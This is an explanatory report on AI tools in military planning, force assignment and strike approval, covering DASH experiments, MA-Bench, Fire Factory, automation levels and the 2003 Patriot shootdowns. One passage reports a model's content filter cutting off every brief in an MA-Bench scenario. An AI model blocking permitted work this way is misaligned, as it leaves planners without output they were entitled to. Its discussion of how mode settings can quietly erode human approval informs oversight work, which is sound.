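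DASH 3 partly tested memory and preparation, and experienced planners working on familiar problems would probably do better than 48 percent. But unfamiliar problems are common in war, and software has a real advantage on them. At DASH 2, a sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would instinctively send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. Software with data on every service's equipment can suggest using the satellite instead.

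The participants were more modest about the tools than the headline figure suggests. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can execute.

An exercise like this also leaves out much of what makes planning hard in war. The briefing material was accurate, but real reports are often late, contradictory or planted by the enemy. People added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't include it. Nobody had to rely on the software for weeks while ammunition ran down and networks failed. An hour is also too short for an opponent to learn the software's patterns. If it always chooses the route that saves the most fuel, an enemy who notices can wait along that route.

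### The 2026 experiments

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how the Air Force linked three tools in May 2026 as part of a larger event called MASH. The first tool recommended actions to take on a target, the second ranked the aircraft, weapons or other means of carrying them out, and the third added the support the mission would need. Different companies had built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

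Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking but could do five or six in that time with the software. He was comparing the second week with the first, so his team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that "initial trends" matched the earlier gains in speed but that the analysis was not finished. No figure for the quality of the plans has been published since.

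A tool's error rate matters more in a chain of tools than when the tool is used alone, because each tool builds on the last one's mistakes. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects anything in between, the chain is right about 73 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, if all 13 battle management steps matched DASH 3's 97 percent, the result would be right about 67 percent of the time. People can stop the chain to fix errors, but every check takes up some of the time the software saved.

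Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during play. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would address one of the main weaknesses of the earlier experiments. The Air Force's account gives no figures for speed or viability, so DASH 3 remains the latest event with a published score for the plans.

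### Working out what the problem is

In DASH, the software received a problem that someone had already defined. A real staff must first define the problem itself, in a step called mission analysis. The staff reads the orders and intelligence, then works out what the mission requires, what limits apply and what the commander still needs to know.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this step. It used ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. In one scenario, the United States is enforcing a no-fly zone to protect Cuban civilians while also preparing for possible regime change. A good brief points out that the two efforts must stay separate, because mixing them would support Russian and Chinese claims that the protection is a pretext for invasion.

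The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated outright in a single document and 33 percent for points a planner has to infer. The models did worst, at 31 percent, on identifying the information a commander needs before deciding. At least six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to notice. Each brief also contained about four of the specific mistakes the experts had listed, such as presenting an uncertain judgement as fact. The content filter on one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every brief in one scenario and four out of five in another, so a headquarters relying on it would have had almost no complete briefs in those two crises.

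Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs to compare with these, so 62 percent may be better or worse than a tired staff would manage. Another language model graded the briefs, after a check against four qualified planners. Those planners agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If experts differ that much over specific pass-or-fail items, a broader verdict such as "viable" probably depends a good deal on who gives it, which is another reason to find out how the Air Force judged DASH 3.

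The 62 and 97 percent results come from different tests of different software, so the gap between them can't be treated as a measurement. But the gap is consistent with the rest of the evidence, in which software does well when people have defined the problem and prepared the data, and much less well when it has to identify what matters.

### Next Generation Command and Control and Thunderforge

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme is mainly meant to give a division's sensors, headquarters and weapons a shared "data layer" on which many applications can run. In June 2026, the Army put the defence company Anduril in charge of that layer, with Palantir and Raft as partners (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Anduril also leads the work with the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin leads it with the 25th. In October, the Army awarded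 nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

If the data layer works, planning tools will need less of the manual preparation that helped the DASH 3 winner. The Army based its choice on ten months of exercises, including one in May in which the 4th Infantry Division had to operate under cyber and electronic attacks. It calls these exercises "operational validations", but its announcement includes no figures on whether plans got better or were produced faster.

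Thunderforge is aimed at higher headquarters, where staffs plan whole campaigns. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft supplying some of the technology. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the Pentagon asked for software that summarises large amounts of information, drafts plans and orders, plays through courses of action and compares their risks. The commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were due to receive it first.

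The only performance figure comes from the contractor, Scale AI, which advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The page also promises results from Thunderforge, but it doesn't show how the 36 percent was measured or whether it came from Thunderforge. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues more broadly that small staffs with AI produce better options faster than large traditional ones, provided that people verify the recommendations and can take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's digital and AI office funded the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

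A saving of 36 percent is much smaller than anything the Air Force reported from DASH, which makes it easier to believe. If a staff spends a third of its time drafting options and the rest reading, arguing, checking and getting approval, software that drafts instantly can save at most a third of that time. To save more, the staff would also have to spend less time on the other work, including checking.

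## How software assigns forces and updates the plan

A course of action might call for strikes on 40 radar sites before dawn, but planners still have to decide which aircraft, crews and bombs go to each site. They spend most of the 72-hour air tasking cycle fitting these assignments together, and have to change some of them when a target moves or an aircraft breaks down. Software can make and revise the assignments quickly, but a small request can lead it to move many units at once.

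### The 72-hour cycle, stage by stage

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe what they think AI-enabled software could do at each stage of the cycle. Times in the table are hours before execution, the start of the day on which crews fly the missions.

| Stage | Hours before execution | Main output | What software could do, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive, with the day's priorities | Not assessed |
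| Target development | 60 to 36 | Ranked list of targets | Large gain, from one shared list in place of many spreadsheets |
| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Weapons and type of aircraft for each target | Collect the data, while experienced planners decide |
| Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, together with choosing weapons | Master air attack plan, due 24 hours before execution | Large gain, from automatic scheduling |
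| Producing the order | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order, special instructions and airspace control order | Large gain, close to pushing a button |
| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | The flights themselves | Not assessed |
| Assessment | During and after execution | Damage reports for the next target list | Existing tools already help |

Each cycle produces the order for a single day, so several cycles run at once. Castro (2002), in the US Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Optimization Models for Allocation of Air Strike Assets with Persistence*, explains that three orders usually exist at once: today's, which crews are flying; tomorrow's, which the staff is producing; and the following day's, which is still in planning. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, the process is iterative, and staffs sometimes run the stages shown in the table in parallel.

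Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to save the most time in target development, allocation and order production. Allocation takes 12 to 18 hours, according to a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compared the dissertation with the Air Force's 2024 manual and found that the process and its timeline had hardly changed. They think software could produce a schedule in minutes, and that people could review and adjust it within a few hours.

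Choosing weapons is the exception. Planners rarely know three days ahead which aircraft will be ready, so squadrons promise a set number of flights with a standard load of weapons. If a target needs something unusual, planners contact the squadron and work out the mission together. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do this reliably, but it could replace many of the phone calls by showing planners and squadrons the same data.

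Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also write that software would speed up steps that take 60 hours of the 72-hour cycle. They seem to get 60 by adding the lengths of stages that overlap. The work from the start of target development to the finished order takes 48 hours, with 12 hours of guidance before it and 12 hours for units to prepare after it. Even if software finished its work instantly, those 24 hours would remain, plus the time people need to review the results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't propose a new length for the whole cycle.

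The proposed model for allocation is the delivery business. FedEx, UPS and Amazon already match packages to vehicles and reschedule continuously as urgent packages come in, and the mathematics of sending weapons from bases to targets is similar. But military software must also estimate whether an aircraft or missile will survive the trip, and account for targets that move to avoid being hit.

Delivery companies also have current data on their vehicles and staff, while the Air Force still keeps much of its equivalent data in local spreadsheets. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a squadron has two F-35s and two pilots free for a strike with long-range missiles, but the software can't assign them without a record that the pilots are qualified to fire that missile.

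Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no tool that manages the whole cycle. The Air Force still builds the tasking order with the Theater Battle Management Core System, which Lockheed Martin developed in the late 1990s, and has installed a newer cloud-based suite called KRADOS at selected operations centres. BAE Systems advertises a product that it says covers most of the stages and creates the ranked target list, "saving hours and improving accuracy". As far as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco could tell, KRADOS is the only one of the newer tools connected to live data in working operations centres.

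### Why a late target upsets the plan

Planners start choosing weapons 48 hours before execution, the target list locks at 36 hours, and the master air attack plan is due at 24 hours. A target that comes in after the lock needs an aircraft, but nearly every suitable one already has a mission.

Suppose a missile launcher turns up 20 hours before execution, and planners reassign two aircraft from an airfield strike to attack the launcher. The new route is longer, so the pair needs more fuel than its tanker can spare. A second tanker can supply the fuel, but that leaves a reconnaissance flight short. The jamming aircraft assigned to protect the airfield strike can't cover both places, and the remaining strike aircraft may be too few to close the runway. To add one target, the staff has to rework four or five other missions, along with their timings and radio frequencies.

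Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that people can't work through these knock-on changes in the time available, except in the simplest cases. One of them saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Franks had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had become urgent.

Software could have helped him, because working out how a change affects the rest of a schedule is mostly calculation. It would have listed other people's missions to change or cancel, but someone would still have had to judge whether the new targets were worth those changes.

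### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call the core of this work the assignment problem. In its simplest form, each unit gets at most one task and each task gets at most one unit. The best plan is the one with the highest score, calculated by multiplying each assigned task's priority by the chance that its unit succeeds, then adding the results.

The table shows an invented case with three units. Task 4 does not exist yet when the staff makes the first plan.

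| Unit's chance of success | Task 1 (priority 10) | Task 2 (priority 8) | Task 3 (priority 5) | Task 4 (priority 12), added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

There are six ways to give three units one task each. The best sends A to task 1, B to task 2 and C to task 3:

(10 × 0.9) + (8 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.7) = 9 + 5.6 + 3.5 = 18.1

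Then task 4 appears, and only A has a good chance at it. If A leaves task 1, B is the best replacement there, and C is worth more on task 2 than on task 3. The new best plan is A to task 4, B to task 1 and C to task 2:

(12 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.8) + (8 × 0.6) = 10.8 + 8 + 4.8 = 23.6

The software has given all three units new assignments and dropped task 3. If it asked an officer only whether to "add task 4", the officer who said yes approved all four changes.

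Suppose task 4 was a mistake, perhaps a decoy or a second report of a target already on the list. The new plan is then worth 12.8, compared with 18.1 for the plan it replaced. If q is the probability that the task 4 target is real, the new plan is worth 12.8 + 10.8q on average, which exceeds 18.1 only when q is above about 49 percent. A program that treats every listed target as certain skips this calculation, so the officer needs to know how sure the intelligence staff are that the target is real.

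Even if the target is real, the plan could fail for lack of data. If A's crew isn't qualified on the weapon that task 4 requires, A's chance of success is zero instead of 0.9. The force ends up with the same 12.8, and the new target survives as well.

### Several weapons on one target

Real forces often send several weapons at one target, and the scores then no longer simply add up. Two missiles that each have a 70 percent chance of destroying a target have a 91 percent chance together, because both fail only 9 percent of the time. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, study this version for air defence, where the targets are incoming aircraft, drones and missiles. They minimise the expected value of the targets that survive:

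Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. If the two missiles above both go to a target worth 10, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

This problem is much harder to solve, because even 20 weapons can be combined in more than a million ways against a single target. Pytlak and colleagues write that solving the problem in its original form takes at least several tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets, which is too slow for missiles that arrive sooner. Newer methods start with a small set of promising combinations, solve the problem using only those, and then search for others that would improve the result, stopping when they find none. These methods can solve problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets, as long as all the targets are known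 at the start.

In practice more targets keep appearing, and a defender who fires everything at the first wave has nothing left for the second. Pytlak and colleagues therefore use receding horizon control, in which the software plans several stages ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again based on what has changed. Their numerical experiments suggest that this works at a useful scale, although the formula takes the values and chances as given. Other software has to estimate what each incoming object is and what it is heading for, and a wrong estimate would produce a wrong assignment even if the mathematics were good.

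### When to replan, and how much to change

Replanning means recomputing an existing plan after something changes. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) gives three examples of events that justify changing an air tasking order after its release: a target is no longer valid, a high-priority target appears, or enemy action threatens friendly forces. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) instead describes interceptor assignments that stay fixed for the whole mission or are updated only at set intervals.

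Without some limit, software can change a plan for almost no benefit. In the example, the first plan scored 18.1, and swapping A and B would have scored 17.9. If A's estimated chance at task 1 drops from 0.90 to 0.87, perhaps because of a new weather report, the first plan's score falls to 17.8 and the software swaps the two units. If the next report restores the 0.90, the software swaps them back. Both crews then have to prepare for a new mission twice because of a difference smaller than the likely error in the estimates.

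Castro, a major in the Brazilian Air Force, found the same instability in realistic strike plans. His models could allocate 156 aircraft at seven bases to 100 targets in seconds on a 2002 personal computer, but a small change in the situation could produce a drastically different plan. He added "persistence incentives," which lower a plan's score for each departure from the previous plan. In a test that added two urgent targets to an order with eight, the incentives cut the number of major changes from five to two. The new plan was still nearly optimal, and units and pilots had less to redo.

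The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In the worked example, the software could subtract points for every unit it moves after task 4 appears:

- At 1 point per move, all three units still move and task 3 goes undone.
- At 2 points, A takes task 4 and B takes task 1, while C stays on task 3. Task 2 goes undone.
- At 3 points, nothing moves, and the software ignores task 4 even though it has the highest priority of all.

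A limit on changes doesn't protect against false targets. If task 4 is a mistake, the plan with two moves is worth 11.5, slightly less than the 12.8 from moving everyone. The limit is still worth having because it makes a new plan easier to check and less disruptive for crews. The 36-hour lock on the target list has similar benefits but is cruder.

### Who approves a change

In an American air operations centre, the air commander approves the master air attack plan before the staff produces the tasking order. The chief of combat operations, normally a lieutenant colonel or colonel, approves changes after the order goes out. According to the U.S. Air Force manual, an offensive duty officer, often a specialist in one type of aircraft, works out how a change would affect the rest of the order and recommends an adjustment. The duty officer must coordinate it with everyone affected, including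 other duty officers, liaison officers and the wings that fly the aircraft. A technician enters the change once the chief or the senior offensive duty officer has approved it. If a change seems to depart from the air commander's guidance, the chief may need to go to the commander directly.

On paper, each change to a published American order needs approval before anyone acts on it, but the manual assumes that officers develop the changes themselves. A duty officer who has spent half an hour finding a spare tanker knows why the plan needs it and what else it was going to do. She has also talked to the people losing the tanker, who might have told her that it has a faulty pump. Software that finds the tanker in a second saves useful time, but those conversations, which also served as a check, may never happen. The approving officer then has only the software's data to go on.

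### Why constant updates are hard to review

Suppose the software recomputes the plan every five minutes and changes ten lines of the order each time. An officer who spends one minute on each changed line needs ten minutes per update, so after an hour she has checked 60 of 120 changes. A second officer could take half the lines, but then one might see that unit A is moving to task 4 and the other that task 3 has lost its unit, without either seeing that the first change caused the second.

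Her approval may also be out of date by the time she gives it. If she approves the two o'clock version at ten past two, the software has already produced two newer ones. The designers have to decide whether her approval applies only to the version she read or also to later ones. If it applies to later ones, she has in effect given standing authorisation for changes she never saw.

Small updates can also add up to a large change that nobody decided to make. In a plan with 12 flights, six updates that each move two flights could leave every flight on a different task from the one the commander approved, although each officer approved only a minor change. A screen that highlights only the differences from the previous version would hide this, so it would help to also show the differences from the last plan the commander approved.

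Officers can still review a plan that changes this quickly. The software could save up routine changes and present them once an hour, interrupting only for urgent ones. It could also show the consequences of each change. For task 4, the screen might show that the change moves A, B and C, drops task 3, gains 5.5 points if the target is real and loses 5.3 if it isn't. An experienced officer could weigh that in well under a minute, and would probably ask where the report of task 4 came from.

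Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to present late changes as options that people can understand, and note that the time saved could go into reviewing plans and exploring alternatives. But they also warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may allow less time and fewer people for the judgements that remain. They argue that a faster process seldom improves operations much unless the military also changes who decides, who validates and who oversees.

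### Fire Factory and other Israeli systems

Israel's Fire Factory is the best-known system reported to assign forces in a real war zone. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), it uses data about targets the military has already approved to calculate how much munition each needs, rank thousands of targets, assign them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. A separate AI system recommends the targets. Fire Factory therefore does much of the work an American staff does to turn the target list into the master air attack plan.

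The Japan Times (2023), which carried the same report, also cites an Israeli military official who said that people vet and approve both the individual targets and the air raid plans. This general statement by one official is the main public evidence of human approval in Fire Factory, and it doesn't cover what happens after approval. If an aircraft drops out and the software moves its targets to three others, the result could count as a new raid plan that needs new approval or as an adjustment to the old one. Bloomberg describes how the system assembles a raid but gives no procedure for updating one.

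A newer system, LOCHEM, helped plan Israel's attacks on Iran in 2026. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who commands the military data unit that manages it, told The Jerusalem Post that the unit's software "helped decide priorities and helped integrate the planning of whole waves of attacks". The software also allowed "quickly changing plans", which Beshi said could include influencing an aircraft's path so that it concentrated on some targets more than others. Plans could therefore be changed during the war, possibly while aircraft were already in the air.

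Beshi listed approval as a step between planning and attack. He didn't say who gives it or whether a changed flight path needs new approval, and he declined to give figures on how the system affected the ranking of targets. The interview comes from the commander responsible for the software, so it is better evidence of what the unit is for than of how well it worked.

The clearest public description of approval is for Fire Weaver, a smaller system for ground forces made by the Israeli arms company Rafael. It links sensors and weapons and assigns each target to the most suitable weapon. Cranny-Evans reports in *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system* that a battalion command post has to approve engagements, and the operators of both the sensor and the weapon must agree before anyone fires. Rafael's representative said the sequence takes five seconds.

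Requiring three agreements per target is stricter than any rule in the public accounts of Fire Factory or LOCHEM. The sensor operator may be looking straight at the target and could confirm within five seconds that it is a tank, but the command post needs longer to ask why the software chose that weapon or which other target the software took it from.

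## How an order is sent, and what human approval can mean

After someone approves a strike, the order has to reach the people who will carry it out. Staff used to relay it by copying a location from one screen to another or reading it out over a radio. Command software can now send it in seconds. This prevents errors in copying and reading out the order, but it also removes people who might have noticed other mistakes.

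### From the approver's screen to the gun

In the artillery headquarters, the duty officer sees a labelled image, the proposed battery and the alternatives. She may not be the only person who approves the strike. In the exercises that Probasco studied, strike requests went up the chain of command, so the person who gave final approval could be reviewing one that other officers had already backed.

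When the duty officer approves, Maven puts the target's details and the fire order into the right format and sends them to AFATDS, the software that the Army and Marines use to command artillery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that Maven also gets its information about the firing units from AFATDS. A usable fire order has to give the target's location and type, the ammunition, the number of rounds and the timing. It doesn't have to include the image the duty officer saw, so the crew can fire without seeing it.

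Maven first sent fire orders to a HIMARS rocket launcher in a 2020 test, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. By 2023 it was generating fire missions through AFATDS in Qatar during real operations. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps could pass a target in under a minute.

The people who receive the order can still question it. American artillery units have a fire direction centre, a small team that turns a target's location into settings for the guns. This team can object that the target is out of range, the battery has run out of the right shells, or the location is too close to friendly troops. Anyone at the gun who sees something unsafe can call "check firing", which stops the shooting. But these checks mostly concern whether the mission is possible and safe for the unit's own side, so they are unlikely to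 catch a farm truck mislabelled as a military target.

### What disappears with the copying

Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said in a presentation quoted by CSIS that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, "where humans were literally moving detections left and right." Each transfer could introduce an error. Military maps give a location as two numbers, which in a common format count in steps of ten metres. A clerk who types 4152 instead of 4512 records the target 3.6 kilometres from its true position.

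Copying information by hand causes problems in other staff work too. The U.S. Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven* describes a helicopter unit in Iraq whose staff manually copied planned flight routes onto the shared map, which added work and chances for error. The unit began developing a way to import the routes directly into Maven.

But somebody who copies an order also reads it. A clerk might recognise the location as a village where the unit delivered aid last week, and ask about it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list less cross-checking among the risks of this software. Generations of officers have learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they receive, but officers may stop doing so if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything."

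Whether direct transmission reduces mistakes overall depends on how often people introduce errors and how often they catch them. In a hypothetical case, officers approve 1,000 orders, 50 of which have the wrong target, and eight people copy each order in turn. Each person has a 1 in 20 chance of noticing a wrong target and a 1 in 200 chance of garbling the order. Together they stop about 17 of the 50 bad orders but spoil about 37 good ones, so about 70 bad orders reach the guns. A direct link would deliver only the original 50 bad orders. If each copyist garbles just 1 order in 1,000, about 41 bad orders get through, fewer than with a direct link.

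The Army has not published either rate. The direct link is probably better in most headquarters, since a clerk who sees only coordinates is unlikely to notice one wrong target in 20. A headquarters can also keep a second check without the copying by sending the image to another person before the order goes out.

Direct transmission can also leave people less able to take over when it fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task with different parts of it automated. Automating the carrying out of decisions helped them most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been doing that step themselves recovered less well. An artillery unit that has not passed an order by hand for a year could have the same trouble when an enemy jams its network.

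Faster transmission also leaves the approving officer less time to change her mind. If a report of civilians arrives 90 seconds after she approves an order, the software may already have sent the order to a crew that is loading the gun, whereas with slower transmission it might still have been waiting on somebody's desk. A cancellation therefore has to travel at least as fast as the order did.

### Ten levels of automation

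In the arrangements described so far, the software acts only after a person approves. Engineers have a standard scale for describing arrangements that require less approval. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater machines that a person operates from a distance while a computer handles some of the work. According to a chapter published by O'Reilly, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the scale to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as a guide to design.

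The table follows the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scale in 2000. The last column applies the scale to a fire order that becomes ready while the duty officer is away from her desk.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens while the officer is away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing goes out |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing goes out |
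| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing goes out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing goes out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Nothing goes out |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | The order goes out when the time is up |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The order goes out and she finds a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | She finds out if she checks |
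| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if it decides to | She may or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to people | The order goes out whatever she wants |

At level 5, the software acts only if a human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes the action. If 40 strike requests arrive in an hour and the officer has time to read 30, the other ten strikes wait for approval at level 5 but go ahead at level 6 without anyone having looked at them. A level 6 system therefore becomes more dangerous when the officer is busy.

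At level 7, the officer learns of each order after the software has sent it. She may be able to stop a second salvo, but the first is already on its way and will continue unless she can recall it in time.

Standing authorisation has no row of its own, because the person gives it before any particular target appears. It can apply to a system at level 7 or above, and its conditions matter more than the level. A commander might let software order fire on rocket launchers in one valley, until midnight, with at most four salvos. Another might let it order fire on any hostile vehicle. Both systems are at level 7 if they report each order afterwards, although the second commander has delegated far more of the decision.

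In the 2000 revision, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level, because one number can't describe a whole system. In the artillery headquarters, the software gathers and analyses information with little human involvement, needs approval when choosing an action, and then transmits the order by itself. An official who calls this a level 5 system and a critic who calls it highly automated can both be right, because they are describing different stages.

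Shneiderman (2020) objects that the scale treats human control as whatever automation leaves over. He proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. For example, sending orders over a direct link with a fast recall button is more automated than copying them by hand, and may also give the officer more control. His approach is harder to apply when there are only seconds to act, because the officer may not have time to press the button.

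### Changing the level without changing the screen

A designer could build several of these arrangements into the same display. Imagine a screen that shows a target, a proposed battery, a 30-second countdown, and buttons marked "approve" and "reject". An administrator's menu, which the duty officer never opens, determines what the software does with a request:

- **Discard it when the countdown ends.** The officer has approval before action.
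- **Send it when the countdown ends.** She has a veto.
- **Send it at once and leave the entry on the screen.** She gets notice afterwards.
- **Send it at once if the target is a rocket launcher, the software is at least 95 percent confident and its map shows no building within 500 metres.** The software has a standing authorisation for those targets and handles the rest under one of the other settings.

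A photograph of the screen wouldn't show which setting was on. The officer herself might not know after a shift change, and under the third setting she could press "approve" for an order that had been sent 20 seconds earlier. The useful evidence for anyone overseeing such a system would be a record of the settings, who can change them and every change they make.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military fields a system, so the military should certify systems before awarding contracts. The argument is persuasive for features such as image quality and the information on the screen, which an operator can't redesign during a war. But if a system has several modes, a commander can loosen oversight in an afternoon by switching modes, without buying anything. Certification would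 therefore have to cover every mode, including those the system's owners say they don't plan to use.

The menu is a hypothetical example, and no public account describes a similar one in Maven. But air defence crews have been able to choose between manual and automatic engagement for decades.

### Aegis and Patriot

CNAS (2021) traces the automation of American air defence to the intense kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then to the threat of atomic air attack on the United States.

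Missiles left defenders even less time than bombers had. A missile that flies just above the waves at 300 metres per second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship reaches it in 83 seconds. In that time, the crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire early enough for the interceptor to reach it at a safe distance. If ten arrive together, a crew that handles them one at a time has about eight seconds for each, so the ship could be lost if every shot needs separate approval.

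That is why the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot have automatic modes, which people can limit in advance. Aegis crews enter rules beforehand, called "doctrine statements", which can depend on a contact's speed, height, direction and identity. The crew can activate a rule when it expects an attack and turn it off afterwards. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as annotated by CNAS (2023), similarly requires confidence that such a weapon will finish its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it will otherwise stop or ask the operator again.

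These limits work only if the software correctly detects when they apply. A clock can enforce "until midnight" very reliably, but a rule that covers only ballistic missiles depends on the system's own software to identify them. One wrong identification can therefore cause a wrong decision and also keep the limit from preventing it.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries hit two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. One was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. A battery's computer identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's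 equipment had lost power without warning its crew. As the aircraft descended towards the runway, its flight path also matched the computer's very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which programmers had based on types from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, with about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that coalition aircraft used.

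US Central Command's investigation found no negligence. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) quotes the investigation's conclusion that the crew fired in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement. Two allies died even though a person made the final decision and followed the rules.

The British inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been a terrible choice against a real missile, so the crew's training discouraged it. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, write that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace of decisions. The Patriot crew had the authority to slow down, but they had very little time and almost no information suggesting they should.

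The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook it for an Iraqi missile and notified an air defence headquarters, which also designated it a missile. Unlike the Tornado battery, which had suffered from being too isolated, this battery consulted its headquarters, but a second opinion is much less useful if it relies on the same mistaken track.

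Defense Science Board (2005), the report of a Pentagon advisory panel, describes Patriot's operation in Iraq as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. The panel thought this approach would be necessary against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to that war, in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

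A system that correctly recognised 99.99 percent of those flights would still have marked about four of them as missiles. With nine real missiles, nearly one alarm in three would have been for a friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false at the same error rate. Whether a setting is reasonable or reckless therefore depends on how many real missiles there are, which can change from one war, or even one night, to the next.

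The panel judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth as well, and did not consider the system a failure. It also recorded a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site, so aircrews were making similar mistakes about Patriot.

After the shootdowns, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also recommended manual operation, safe areas for friendly aircraft and better communications. It added that "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." Here "autonomous" probably refers to batteries operating without their headquarters, as it did in the British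 inquiry.

Manual operation alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down was already firing manually. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, but rightly emphasised that this would require new software, displays and training. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) likewise attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley drew on more than 35 years of experience with Army air defence, including work to make Patriot operators more vigilant after 2003.

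### Attack orders outside air defence

Outside air defence, no public evidence shows a command system sending attack orders without human approval. In the public accounts of Maven, Agent Network and Israel's Fire Factory, people decide whether to attack.

Some autonomous weapons, which are distinct from command systems, attack without a further human decision. Drones in Ukraine can use onboard software to continue their missions after jamming cuts the link to their operators. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Harpy-class loitering munitions among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

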